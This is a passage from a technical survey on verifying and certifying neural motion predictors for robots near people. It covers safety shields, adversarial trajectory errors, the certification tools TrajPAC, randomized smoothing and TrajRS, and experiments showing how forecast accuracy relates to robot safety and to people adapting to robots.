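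The small network has two layers of 32 units. In one version of the indoor experiment, it has about 2,000 parameters and the large network has about 256 million. The requirement has to hold for every list of numbers that the large network could send, so the guarantee about the small network holds even if the large network's output is completely wrong about the scene.

Indoors, the robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions across the half-circle in front of it. Under one of the five requirements, the network must not choose to move forward if the three middle readings are all 0.2 metres or less. The other four forbid turning towards an obstacle at the side or driving forward past one. Outdoors, a four-legged robot must not walk out of its area, and the safety sensors report its position and heading.

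The team's verifier, an extension of the tool ε-ProVe, divides the input space into boxes and marks those in which the network appears always to obey the requirements. It decides by sampling points in each box, so the guarantee is statistical. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume contains violations. While the robot runs, actions from the certified boxes go ahead unchecked, and a shield examines all other actions and replaces any that are unsafe.

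The certified share was 99.4% for a simple two-dimensional test world, 78.9% and 91.2% for two versions of the indoor task, and 82.7% outdoors. The calculations took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. In the indoor and outdoor simulations, the shield reduced the rate of violations from between 1.3% and 2.7% to zero, and it changed about 1% of actions or fewer. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is true of most of the tasks, but in the indoor version with the 256-million-parameter model the success rate dropped from 80% to 68%.

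Violations might fill only 0.5% of the certified boxes' volume and still be common if the robot spends most of its time in that part. The team accounts for this in its theorem by multiplying the violating volume by the greatest density with which the robot visits any region. If visits were spread evenly, the bound on violations for the first indoor version would be about 0.4% of steps. If some region received 100 times its even share, the bound would be about 39%, which is too high to guarantee much.

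The team also tried the method on a real wheeled robot. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 28% of runs without it, and it reached the target equally often in both cases. The difference in collisions is large enough to take seriously, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15%.

The specification is the weak point where people are concerned. The requirement about moving forward applies only when all three middle readings are short. At 0.2 metres those three beams span about 12 centimetres, so an ankle could interrupt only one or two of them, and the requirement would not stop the network from driving forward. The requirements also treat every obstacle as stationary. Each action in the indoor simulation lasts a quarter of a second, and in that time a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres, twice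 the distance at which the requirement begins to apply. Corsi and colleagues leave rules about sequences of events and about several moving agents to future work.

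## Certificates against small errors in observed motion

A camera never records a person's path exactly, so a predictor should not change its forecast much when the recorded path is off by a few centimetres. Exact solvers could in principle prove that a predictor meets this requirement, but most pedestrian predictors are too large and too random for them. Researchers have therefore developed certificates that only require running the predictor many times on slightly altered paths.

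### Why a few centimetres matter

A predictor calculates speed and direction from the differences between successive positions, so an error in one position causes a forecast error that grows with the length of the forecast. In the standard test, positions are 0.4 seconds apart and the predictor forecasts the next 12. A very simple predictor would repeat the person's last step 12 times. If the last recorded position is 3 centimetres too far forward and the one before it is 3 centimetres too far back, that step appears 6 centimetres too long, and the final forecast position is 75 centimetres too far ahead (3 + 12 × 6).

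A neural network uses more of a person's path than the last step, which can dampen small errors in observed motion, but it can also amplify them. If the network has learned that people who slow down at the kerb usually wait, a small error that makes someone appear to slow down may switch its forecast from crossing to waiting.

Researchers test how much a small error in observed motion can harm a forecast by searching for the most damaging one, called an adversarial error. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* for models that predict the paths of other cars. Their program starts from the true path and calculates which small change would increase the forecast error fastest. It makes that change, moves the path back within the permitted limit if necessary, and repeats. Further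 constraints ensure that a real car could drive the altered path.

Changes of up to 25 centimetres in the observed motion raised the average error of the network Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres on recordings of German roundabouts. Another network, ADAPT, was much less accurate on the unaltered recordings, but its error rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. The attack in *DTP-Attack* (2026) increased prediction errors by factors of 1.9 to 4.2 with small changes to the path. When used to make a predictor misjudge a road user's intention, it succeeded in 41% to 81% of cases with changes below 45 centimetres.

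A certificate against the worst error of a given size also covers every ordinary error of that size, whatever its cause. It is therefore useful even though few pedestrians try to fool a car with the way they walk, and random camera errors usually do much less harm than the worst ones.

### Label robustness and pure robustness

A classifier is robust if its label stays the same when its input changes slightly. A forecast is a list of positions and nearly always changes a little, so a definition of robustness must specify how much change is acceptable and what to measure it from. *TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions. Both use the average displacement error D, a maximum error r in each recorded coordinate, and a maximum acceptable distance s. The errors may affect the neighbours' recorded paths as well as the person's own.

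- A predictor has label robustness at a recorded scene if every forecast Y that it can produce from any permitted alteration satisfies D(Y, Y_true) ≤ s, where Y_true is what the person actually did.
- It has pure robustness if, for every such Y, the predictor can produce some forecast Ŷ from the unaltered scene with D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s.

The second definition asks for "some forecast" because many predictors draw their forecasts at random.

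A predictor that always forecasts that a pedestrian will wait, whatever small errors the camera makes, is purely robust because its forecast never changes, but it is wrong if she crosses the road. A predictor with a label limit of 1 metre keeps each forecast within 1 metre of her true path, but its forecasts can still differ from each other by 2 metres. It could forecast a path 1 metre to her left from the clean recording and 1 metre to her right from an altered one. If a predictor gives a single forecast, its error on an altered recording is at most its error on the clean recording plus the change in the forecast.

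Checking label robustness requires a recording of what the person did next. Schumann and colleagues object that if the altered path were the real one, the person might not have been able to reach the recorded future from it. This objection is fair if the alteration represents a different movement, but weaker if it represents a camera error, because then the person did walk the original path and the recorded future is the right comparison.

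### TrajPAC: a linear stand-in for the network

Zhang, Xu and colleagues built TrajPAC, a tool that tests either kind of robustness. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the type of statistical guarantee the tool gives.

The tool draws many altered versions of the scene at random, with every coordinate within r of its recorded value. It runs the predictor on each one and measures the distance D between the new forecast and either the true future or the original forecast. It then fits a linear function of the coordinates to these distances, choosing the coefficients to minimise λ, the largest misfit in the sample.

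The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each coordinate should simply go to whichever end of its range increases the function. Suppose the fitted distance is 0.40 metres for the recorded path, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 5, r is 0.03 metres and λ is 0.20 metres. The upper bound is then

0.40 + 5 × 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.75 metres.

If s is 1 metre, the answer is "yes". If the bound is above s, TrajPAC searches for an actual violation among the samples and at the corner of the box where the linear function is largest. It returns "no" if it finds one and "unknown" if it doesn't.

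The number of samples K has to satisfy

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1),

where T is the number of past positions and N is the number of neighbours. With confidence 1 − η, at most a share ε of all altered scenes, drawn in the same way, then have distances that differ from the linear function by more than λ. For ε = η = 0.01 and T = 8, this requires about 4,300 samples for a person walking alone and 20,300 for a person with five neighbours. The number grows because every coordinate has its own coefficient to fit. The bench network from the earlier sections has 1,950 input numbers, so it would need about 391,000 samples.

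TrajPAC reduces this by fitting in two stages. It uses one batch of samples to find which coordinates matter most, and a second batch to refit only those. Zhang and colleagues used 12,000 samples in the second stage for three of their four predictors, which allows up to 54 adjustable coefficients under the guarantee. The fourth predictor, MID, is a diffusion model and so slow that 10,000 samples would take about 20 hours, so they used 3,000 in the second stage, which allows up to nine coefficients.

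The TrajPAC experiments covered 15 recorded paths, three from each of the five scenes in the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings. The permitted error in the observed motion was 3 centimetres per coordinate, and the limits were 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. TrajPAC found violations of label robustness on 13 of the 15 paths for the predictor AgentFormer, but on only two for MemoNet. Accuracy on clean data did not predict this difference, since the two predictors had average errors of 0.39 and 0.40 metres.

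Part of the difference may come from randomness in the predictors rather than from camera errors. The score counts only the best of 20 random forecasts, so over tens of thousands of runs, an unlucky set of 20 could break the limit even on a clean path. AgentFormer violated pure robustness on only three paths, which suggests that many of its label failures came from forecasts that were already poor.

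A "yes" from TrajPAC is also weaker than a proof, since up to 1% of the altered scenes may still break the limit, and an adversary would pick those. Random sampling rarely reaches the corners of the box, where a linear function has its maximum. With one person and 16 coordinates, the chance that a sample has every coordinate in the quarter of its range nearest a particular corner is about one in 4.3 billion. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer directly, and found no violation in any case where TrajPAC had returned "yes". This is reassuring, although a stronger attack might have found one.

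The linear function's coefficients also show which positions affect the forecast most. In the scene examined in detail, these were usually the person's own most recent positions, as the repeated-step example would suggest. Trajectron++ was also sensitive to the paths of two neighbours who were walking away, and engineers might not think to protect those measurements.

### Smoothing the predictor

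In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) use randomised smoothing to change the predictor instead of testing it as it is. The method adds random Gaussian noise to the recorded path, runs the predictor, repeats this many times, and combines the forecasts into one. This procedure is in effect a new predictor, called the smoothed predictor, and there is a mathematical limit on how much its forecast can change when the recorded path changes slightly.

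The limit exists because the noisy copies form a cloud around the recorded path. A small error in the recording moves the cloud slightly, and the new cloud overlaps most of the old one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and R the size of the error over the whole path, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. If some outcome has probability p under the original cloud, then under the moved cloud it has a probability of at least

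Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, if R is half of σ, an outcome with a probability of 90% keeps a probability of at least 78%. The formula holds for any network, since it depends only on the noise.

**Median smoothing** takes the median of the noisy forecasts, separately for each coordinate. The formula implies that an error of size R cannot move this median outside the original forecasts' Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles. With σ = 0.2 metres and R = 0.1 metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy forecasts have the pedestrian end up less than 4.1 metres away and 69% have her end up less than 4.7 metres away, no error of up to 0.1 metres can move the smoothed forecast outside that range.

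**Mean smoothing** takes the average, which a single extreme forecast could move by any amount, so it needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each coordinate. Bahari and colleagues take the smallest and largest values that the predictor produces on the training data, and cut off anything outside them. If m is the smoothed forecast, the bounds are

l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) ± R/σ).

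If the range is 10 metres wide, m is in the middle and R is again half of σ, the bounds are 1.9 metres on either side of m. They would be just as wide if all the noisy forecasts agreed to within a centimetre, because the formula uses only their mean and the range. The median gave considerably smaller bounds in the experiments. Bahari and colleagues suggest that this is because outliers affect the mean more, but the form of the bound must also contribute.

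Noise makes forecasts worse, so a denoiser cleans each noisy path before it reaches the predictor. The denoiser is a small diffusion model that has learned what walking paths look like by removing noise from them step by step. It reduces noise of 0.40 metres to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for a simple moving average. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the predictor together are still a function of the noisy path. Denoising also tightens the bounds for a given accuracy. When the final error is 1.2 metres, half the diameter of the certified region falls from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

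### How large the certified regions are

Bahari and colleagues tested four predictors on the pedestrian benchmark TrajNet++, with nine past positions, 100 noisy copies of each path and R = 0.1 metres. The certified worst case in the table is the distance from the person's true final position to the farthest point of the certified region. All values are in metres.

| Predictor | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified worst case |
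|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, and the most accurate predictor again does not have the best guarantee. However, the certified regions are so large that in 46% to 57% of the test cases they contained at least one other pedestrian. If a robot treated the whole region as occupied, the overlap with other people might be tolerable in an open square but not in a crowd.

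Attacking the network directly gives an idea of whether the bounds are needlessly loose. In the supplement to the published version, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), an attack of size 0.1 metres on a subset of the data raised the original EqMotion's final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The smoothed version's guaranteed worst case was 1.87 metres. This is only slightly worse than the error one attack caused in the unprotected network, and stronger attacks may exist.

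Raising the noise level σ makes the certified regions smaller but not necessarily better, because with enough noise the forecasts hardly depend on what the person did. A predictor that ignores the observed path and always gives the same answer has a certified region of zero width, but it is useless. Comparing such certificates therefore also requires comparing the predictors' accuracy.

The theorem also concerns exact percentiles, which 100 samples can only estimate. The 69th of 100 sorted forecasts could easily lie anywhere from about the 60th to the 78th percentile of the true distribution. A rigorous bound would need to be wider to allow for this, but the outline of the algorithm includes no step that widens it. Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC for being merely probabilistic, but the difference is smaller than they suggest as long as their own bounds come from samples.

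Smoothing increased the time per forecast only from 0.07 to 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card, because the card can process the 100 copies in parallel. The denoiser may be useful even without a certificate. In simulated crowds, noise in the observed positions raised a robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and adding the denoiser lowered it to 15.1%.

### When there are two plausible futures

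Suppose that in half of the noisy forecasts a pedestrian crosses a 4-metre lane, and in the other half she waits at the kerb. The mean forecast puts her standing in the middle of the lane, where she will almost certainly not stop. The median is unstable in this case, since a few more forecasts of one outcome move it by the full 4 metres. The median's certified bounds would be correct, but they would span the whole lane, which is too wide to be much help to a driver.

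Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, avoid this by sorting the noisy forecasts into clusters. Their method discards the most extreme values within each cluster, averages the rest, and picks one of the averages at random, with probability proportional to the number of forecasts in its cluster. The certificate is a lower limit on the probability that the result falls in one of several small regions, for any error in the observed motion up to a given radius. For the pedestrian, there would be one region across the road and one at the kerb. On data from a driving simulator, the resulting distribution was on average 27% closer to the true one than the distribution from the best earlier smoothing method.

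When a predictor has several outputs, Bahari and colleagues certify each one separately. For EqMotion with 20 outputs, the certified worst-case error drops from 2.07 to 1.38 metres. But the 1.38-metre figure is for the output with the smallest certified error, and choosing that output requires knowing where the person went.

Smoothing can also increase a predictor's errors. Schumann and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres to the positions that ADAPT received from the roundabout recordings. Its average error rose from 0.54 to 1.50 metres on clean data and from 0.66 to 1.58 metres under attack. Adding noise to the cars' control inputs instead, which keeps the noisy paths drivable, reduced both errors slightly. For Trajectron++ without retraining, noise in the positions worked better. It cut the error under attack from 4.99 to 1.41 metres, although the clean error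 rose from 0.12 to 0.34 metres. The only way to know which kind of noise suits a predictor seems to be to try both.

### TrajRS: a radius instead of a region

Bahari and colleagues fix the size of the error and calculate how far the forecast can move. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJRS*, instead fix the acceptable distance s from the true future and calculate the certified radius, which is the largest error for which the forecast stays within s.

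Their program makes many noisy copies of the past paths and counts how often the forecast is within s of what really happened. From this count it calculates a value p that, with 99.9% confidence, is no higher than the true probability. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

This follows from the earlier formula, because an error of size R cannot lower the probability from p to below one half. For example, if σ = 0.3 metres and p = 0.84, the radius R is about 0.3 metres.

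Zhang and colleagues apply this to two requirements. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" requires the best of 20 forecasts to be within s. "Robustness for all possible predictions" requires every forecast to be within s, although in practice the program accepts a noisy copy if it finds with confidence that at least 99% of its forecasts are.

For the best-of-20 version, they measured average errors in metres on 500 samples from ETH/UCY:

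| Predictor | Original | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| MID | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| MemoNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

In the last column, Trajectron++ and MID became more accurate with noise of 1 metre. This is surprising because someone walking at 1.3 metres per second moves only about half a metre between recorded positions, so the noise nearly hides the movement. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to clustering, which removes stray forecasts. The scoring probably contributes too, because the program sorts all the noisy forecasts into 20 clusters and selects the cluster centre closest to the true future. Noise spreads the centres out, so it is more likely that one of them is close to the true future.

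For the stricter requirement, they give certified radii for one path from the ETH/UCY scene Hotel, with σ = 0.3 metres. With s = 2 metres, Trajectron++ and MID both reached 0.73 metres, while AgentFormer and MemoNet got no certificate. With s = 5 metres, AgentFormer reached 0.70 metres and MemoNet 0.56 metres.

The two predictors have the same radius because both reached the maximum that can be certified with the 1,000 noisy copies the program used. Even if all the copies pass, the program can be confident only that p is at least about 0.993, for which the formula gives a radius of about 0.74 metres. Readers can therefore learn little from this radius about how robust either predictor is, or which is better.

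### What the TrajRS certificate covers

TrajRS needs the true future as an input, so it can't certify a forecast while a car is driving. It can only show how a predictor would have performed with errors in recorded scenes. That is useful for comparing predictors or assembling evidence before release, provided that the recorded scenes resemble the ones the car will meet. The median bounds of Bahari and colleagues don't have this limitation, since a robot can calculate them from the noisy forecasts alone. But they only limit how far the forecast can move, and guaranteeing coverage, meaning that the person will be inside the region, requires calibration on data.

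The radius R applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a forecast meets the requirement. After an error of size R in the observed motion, at least half of the noisy forecasts still meet it. The program returns only one path selected from these forecasts, and the theorem does not guarantee that this path meets the requirement.

A 2-metre limit on average error is generous for something as narrow as a pedestrian. If a woman steps off the kerb and crosses at 0.75 metres per second, but the predictor expects her to stay at the kerb, the average error over the 12 predicted positions is 1.95 metres, so the forecast counts as safe. By the end she is 3.6 metres from her predicted position, which could be the far side of the lane. TrajPAC's limit of 1 metre is stricter, but it also applies to the average over the path, so it allows larger errors at the end.

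The certified radius limits the combined error across all recorded positions. If an error of 0.73 metres is spread evenly over one person's eight positions, each may be off by 0.73/√8, or about 0.26 metres. With five neighbours in the scene, there are 48 positions, and each may be off by about 0.11 metres. Bahari and colleagues' radius of 0.1 metres, spread over nine positions, allows just over 0.03 metres each. A single position off by 0.25 metres, the smallest limit in Schumann and colleagues' attacks, would be outside that certificate.

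Measuring errors by their total size also fails to separate harmless errors from harmful ones. If a badly aligned camera shifts all nine positions 10 centimetres to the left, the total error is 30 centimetres, three times the permitted radius, but most predictors would shift their forecast by only 10 centimetres. The error in the first example, which lengthened the last step by 6 centimetres, had a total size of only about 4 centimetres but moved the forecast by 75 centimetres.

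Certificates from smoothing apply only to the smoothed predictor. If engineers certify a smoothed version of Trajectron++ but install the original network because it runs faster, they have no guarantee about the car's forecasts. The installed software has to add the same amount of noise and combine the forecasts in the same way. This is practical with the 100 noisy copies of each input that Bahari and colleagues use, but much less so with the 10,000 in TrajRS's main experiments.

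TrajPAC tests the original network, but too slowly to use on the road. Collecting the samples for one scene takes about 13 minutes with Trajectron++ and about 15 hours with MID, at the speeds Zhang, Xu and colleagues report for an ordinary desktop computer.

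## Why a proof about the network is not a proof about the person

If a verifier could check any property of any network in a second, the exponential growth in ReLU combinations would no longer matter. The engineers at the bench could then prove a great deal about their motion predictor, but they still wouldn't know whether the worker's hand will be where the network predicts.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as taking three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ that S should have in E. A query about a network alone needs little from E beyond a range of permitted inputs, but a proof that the arm never hits the worker needs much more, because the worker is part of E.

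Seshia and colleagues find problems with both usual ways of modelling people. If the model allows everything people might do, as verifiers often assume for other environments, it produces so many false alarms in city traffic that the results are useless. If engineers learn the model from data, the guarantee depends on the amount and quality of the data. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the verifier to account for uncertainty in the learned model. For example, if engineers estimate from the data that a driver looks away in 5% to 20% of cases, the proof should hold for every value in that range.

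A faster verifier would not remove the three difficulties that Kress-Gazit and colleagues identify as particular to people: specifying what a good interaction is, dealing with how people adapt to the robot, and handling the variation between people.

### No formula for a correct forecast

A verification query needs a formula for the outputs that the requirement forbids, and nobody can write one that means "wrong forecast". Recorded data don't provide one either, because a recording shows only one of the things a person might have done. If a recording shows a woman pausing at the kerb and then crossing, it is compatible with a forecast that she would cross with a probability of 60% and also with a forecast of 90%.

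Engineers can check a predictor's probabilities over many cases. Of all the pedestrians for whom it forecast a 70% chance of crossing, about 70% should cross. But different predictors can pass this check. Suppose half the people who pause at this kerb are commuters, all of whom cross, and half are waiting for a bus, of whom 40% cross. A predictor that outputs 70% for everyone passes. One that outputs 100% for the commuters and 40% for the others also passes, and is far more useful to a driver. A predictor that also distinguished people who can see their bus coming might be better still.

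Seshia and colleagues suggest that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary, and that designers should instead specify the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a car should keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement is easy to write and doesn't mention forecasts. But whether the car keeps its distance from a pedestrian depends on how both of them move, so proving it still requires a model of the pedestrian.

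Some requirements are hard to write even for the whole system. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people must also perceive a robot as safe, which may take a much larger margin than avoiding contact does. Failures also range in seriousness, from coming too close to a person to dropping an object the person and the robot are carrying together.

### A verified handover meets ten volunteers

Webster and colleagues compared a formal result about a handover with what people did. Their robot holds out an object and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, and the model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. In the formal model, the person always looked, reached and pulled correctly, and the robot never dropped the object.

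Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded, which is below the requirement. The robot lost its grip in two of the failures, misjudged the position of the hand in three, and didn't register the pull in seven. Webster and colleagues attribute all seven to people pulling more gently than in other attempts. Four volunteers had no failures, while one, a postdoctoral roboticist, had four.

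The conditions favoured a successful handover. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and all were trying to make it work. The model checker's result was still correct, because it applied to a person who always pulls hard enough.

The team then adjusted the simulator to match the failures it had observed, partly by allowing pulls as weak as 1 newton instead of 5. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of the handovers succeeded. This agrees closely with the experiment, but the team had tuned the simulator to the same ten people, so the agreement doesn't show how well the simulator would predict handovers with other people.

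### Many recordings of few people

Engineers can use one model for all robots of the same type, but as Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out, there is no "typical" human. A large dataset may still contain few people. The motion recordings in Human3.6M, for example, come from 11 actors. If one worker in 20 has an unusual habit, such as leaning on the bench before reaching, the chance that none of 11 people has it is 0.95^11, or 57%. Recording the same 11 people for longer doesn't change this, and a 95% chance of including at least one person with the habit requires 59 people.

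Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictor and the cases it is used on. It can come from new situations as well as new people. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on networks that predict the movements of other road users. They trained the network Wayformer on four collections of driving recordings. Its average error, counting only the best of six forecasts, was 0.50 metres on recordings from the same collections that were not used in training, and 0.57 metres on a fifth collection. But the error was 0.87 metres in 50 scenes from the fifth collection where road users had to react to each other, which is the kind of scene where a car most needs a good forecast.

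Statistical methods can correct for some kinds of shift if engineers know how the new cases differ from the old ones. This is harder when the robot itself causes the difference.

### Forecasts depend on what the robot does

Researchers usually describe a motion predictor as estimating P(future | past). Near a robot, the probability that matters is

P(future | past, robot policy),

where the policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. People respond to what a robot does, so recordings made beside one robot show how people behave under that robot's policy.

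Suppose the engineers at the bench record workers beside a slow arm. When a worker reaches for a tray as the arm approaches, she completes the reach 99 times in 100 and pulls back once. The prediction spheres follow the completed reach, so they contain her hand when she completes it and miss it when she pulls back. Their coverage in this situation is 99%.

Six months later, the factory doubles the arm's speed, partly because the predictor has worked so well. Workers find the faster arm alarming and now pull back 20 times in 100, so coverage drops to 80%.

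The network has not changed, so any proof about it still holds. Its inputs may look the same too, because a worker can move identically in the two seconds before she pulls back and the two seconds before she completes the reach. A program that looks for unusual inputs would then find nothing wrong. Pulling back may move her hand out of danger, but her elbow can swing outwards into the robot arm's path.

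One remedy is to also give the network the robot's planned motion as an input. The bench network would still have to extrapolate from recordings of people beside a slow arm to predict how they respond to a fast one. Planning also becomes circular, because the arm's motion and the forecast depend on each other.

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, used a network that predicts the paths of the people and the robot together. Their controller discourages the robot from leaving its predicted path, but it also has other objectives, such as reaching the goal. The team suspects that when the robot left its predicted path to meet these objectives, the predictions for the people became invalid too.

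### Accuracy on recordings and performance in use

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much this feedback matters for cars. In a recording, the car's movements are fixed whatever the predictor outputs. On the road, changing the predictor changes how the car drives, which changes how other road users respond and therefore what the predictor has to predict. The researchers call this difference between recordings and real driving the dynamics gap.

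Tran and colleagues ran eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users respond to the car, using 50 scenarios for each combination. They compared the predictors' errors with a combined score for safety, speed and comfort. With the simpler planner, errors on previously recorded data did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors on the recordings tended to go with better driving. When they measured the errors during the drives instead, smaller errors went with better driving for both planners.

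They calculate that the dynamics gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the other. On the same scale, considering several forecasts instead of one explains 70% of the mismatch with the simpler planner, and all the factors together add up to 142%, so these figures are not shares of a whole. The experiment is good evidence that feedback matters, but it doesn't show exactly how much.

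A predictor's speed also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, a predictor that assumed constant velocity took a millisecond and gave the best driving score, 0.753 out of 1. A method that searches for similar past scenes took about a quarter of a second and scored 0.530.

Bouzidi and colleagues removed the feedback by having the other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car did. This let them test a perfect forecast, which was the recorded future. One of their planners uses only the most probable forecast, and the other, a contingency planner, prepares for several at once and delays choosing between them. The table gives some of the results for the 50 interactive scenes. Errors are for the best of six forecasts, except that the simple motion rules were tested with both one and six.

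| Predictor | Average error (metres) | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| MTR (65 million parameters) | 0.94 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini (9 million parameters) | 0.98 | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 6% |
| Simple motion rules | 2.93 (one forecast), 1.52 (six) | 18% | 4% |

One collision is 2% of 50 scenes, so small differences between predictors mean little. The difference between planners is more convincing, since the contingency planner had fewer collisions under every predictor tested. The other planner collided in six scenes even with a perfect forecast.

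In experiments with real people, accurate prediction has looked less useful than it did in Tran and colleagues' simulator. Poddar and colleagues had three people and a self-balancing robot cross a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. Their network's average error was 0.257 metres, compared with 0.389 metres for a predictor that assumed constant velocity, but the robot was not significantly safer or quicker with the network. There were only 20 trials per predictor, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The network's advantage in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks, because the 0.257 metres is for 20 forecasts at a time and probably counts only the closest. With a single forecast, the network's error was 0.357 metres.

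The largest of these experiments is Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance in Constrained Spaces*. Eighty participants worked in pairs in a square 3.5 metres wide, building towers of coloured blocks on six small tables while a robot drove between the tables. Each pair completed five rounds. The robot's controller stayed the same, but its way of predicting people changed:

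- it ignored people entirely;
- it assumed that they would stand still;
- it assumed that they would keep the same velocity;
- it used a transformer trained on recordings of pedestrians;
- it used CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robots cooperate to avoid collisions.

Motion capture gave the robot everyone's position, so camera errors were not a factor. Lower forecast error was associated with lower productivity, both for the people and for the team including the robot. Forecast error was not significantly related to people's discomfort or perceived workload. The transformer had done well in a competition on recorded data, but here it was less accurate than a constant-velocity model.

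The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest, and its team was more productive than the teams with the transformer or CoHAN. One participant wrote that it "seemed more predictable", but people reported more discomfort with it than with the transformer.

Stratton and colleagues attribute the weak link between accuracy and performance partly to how accuracy is measured. Average displacement error is the same whether a forecast is half a metre ahead of a person or half a metre behind, but the consequences can be very different. If the forecast lags, the robot may calculate that it has time to pass in front of her, and then block her way.

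These errors came from live forecasts, with people responding to the robot, so the dynamics gap can't explain why accuracy didn't help. The predictors also differed in other ways, including how often they updated the robot's plan. CoHAN did so 8 times a second and the constant-velocity predictor 50 times. Four predictors are too few to separate these influences. Still, the results suggest that engineers need to test a predictor in use and should measure the robot's performance directly instead of inferring it from forecast error.

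### People adapt to the robot

Stratton and colleagues also measured who gave way. Their score is positive if a person's or robot's movement helps to avoid a future collision, zero if it does nothing to avoid one, and negative if it makes the collision more direct. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average people there did not give way.

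The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot 24.5. Participants in Michigan often ignored the small robot and reached around it. CoHAN's cooperation assumption worked badly in Michigan, with an average error of 1.51 metres compared with 0.95 in Toulouse. The other predictors' average errors differed by at most 0.22 metres between the sites. The robot's size is a plausible cause, but the Michigan participants were also younger, and the team could not rule out cultural differences.

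In Toulouse, people also took less direct paths when the robot moved faster. That is only a correlation, but this kind of response would make forecasts at the bench fail after the arm's speed doubled.

People may also change over months of working with the same robot. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, people become less cautious as they get used to a machine, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles, but they give no measurements. The 2026 experiment can't be used to measure this effect, because each participant attended one session of at most 50 minutes and the order of the predictors varied to cancel out learning.

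If workers do leave less room, the danger can increase even if the predictor stays just as accurate. Suppose that at first 1% of prediction failures lead to contact, because workers keep well away from the arm. If they later work closer to it and the figure rises to 5%, contact becomes five times as frequent for the same rate of prediction failures. Engineers who monitor only the predictor's coverage would not notice the increase.

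Adaptation can also work in both directions. Workers who learn that the arm always stops may reach closer to it, which makes it stop more often. The factory may then reduce the safety margin to recover the lost time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call for studies of such feedback loops and suggest that similar ones may explain why driving customs differ around the world.

### What opacity adds

Some of these problems would remain even if neural networks were easy to understand. Any model of human behaviour, however transparent, has to cope with the lack of a formula for a correct forecast, differences between people, and their responses to the robot. Webster and colleagues wrote their formal model by hand, with assumptions anyone could read, and the constant-velocity rule is a single line of arithmetic, but both can be wrong about people.

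Opacity makes it harder to find out which assumption has failed. CoHAN's assumption that people cooperate is explicit, so Stratton and colleagues could measure cooperation and show that the assumption was false. The transformer performed better, but they could only suggest, as an explanation, that its training data had included less cooperative people. Webster and colleagues could find and correct the assumption that the robot never drops anything. If a neural network had learned that people always pull firmly, that assumption would not be stored in any single number, and retraining the network might change other predictions too.

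Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the requirement, that the system can check while it runs and that, ideally, a human operator can understand. The shield's speed limit for hands fits this description. The assumption that workers respond to a fast arm as they did to a slow one is harder to check, because it concerns how often something happens. A rise in pulling back from 1% to 20% would show up within a few dozen reaches, but a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could take thousands to detect.

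### Can a robot be safe with a poor predictor?

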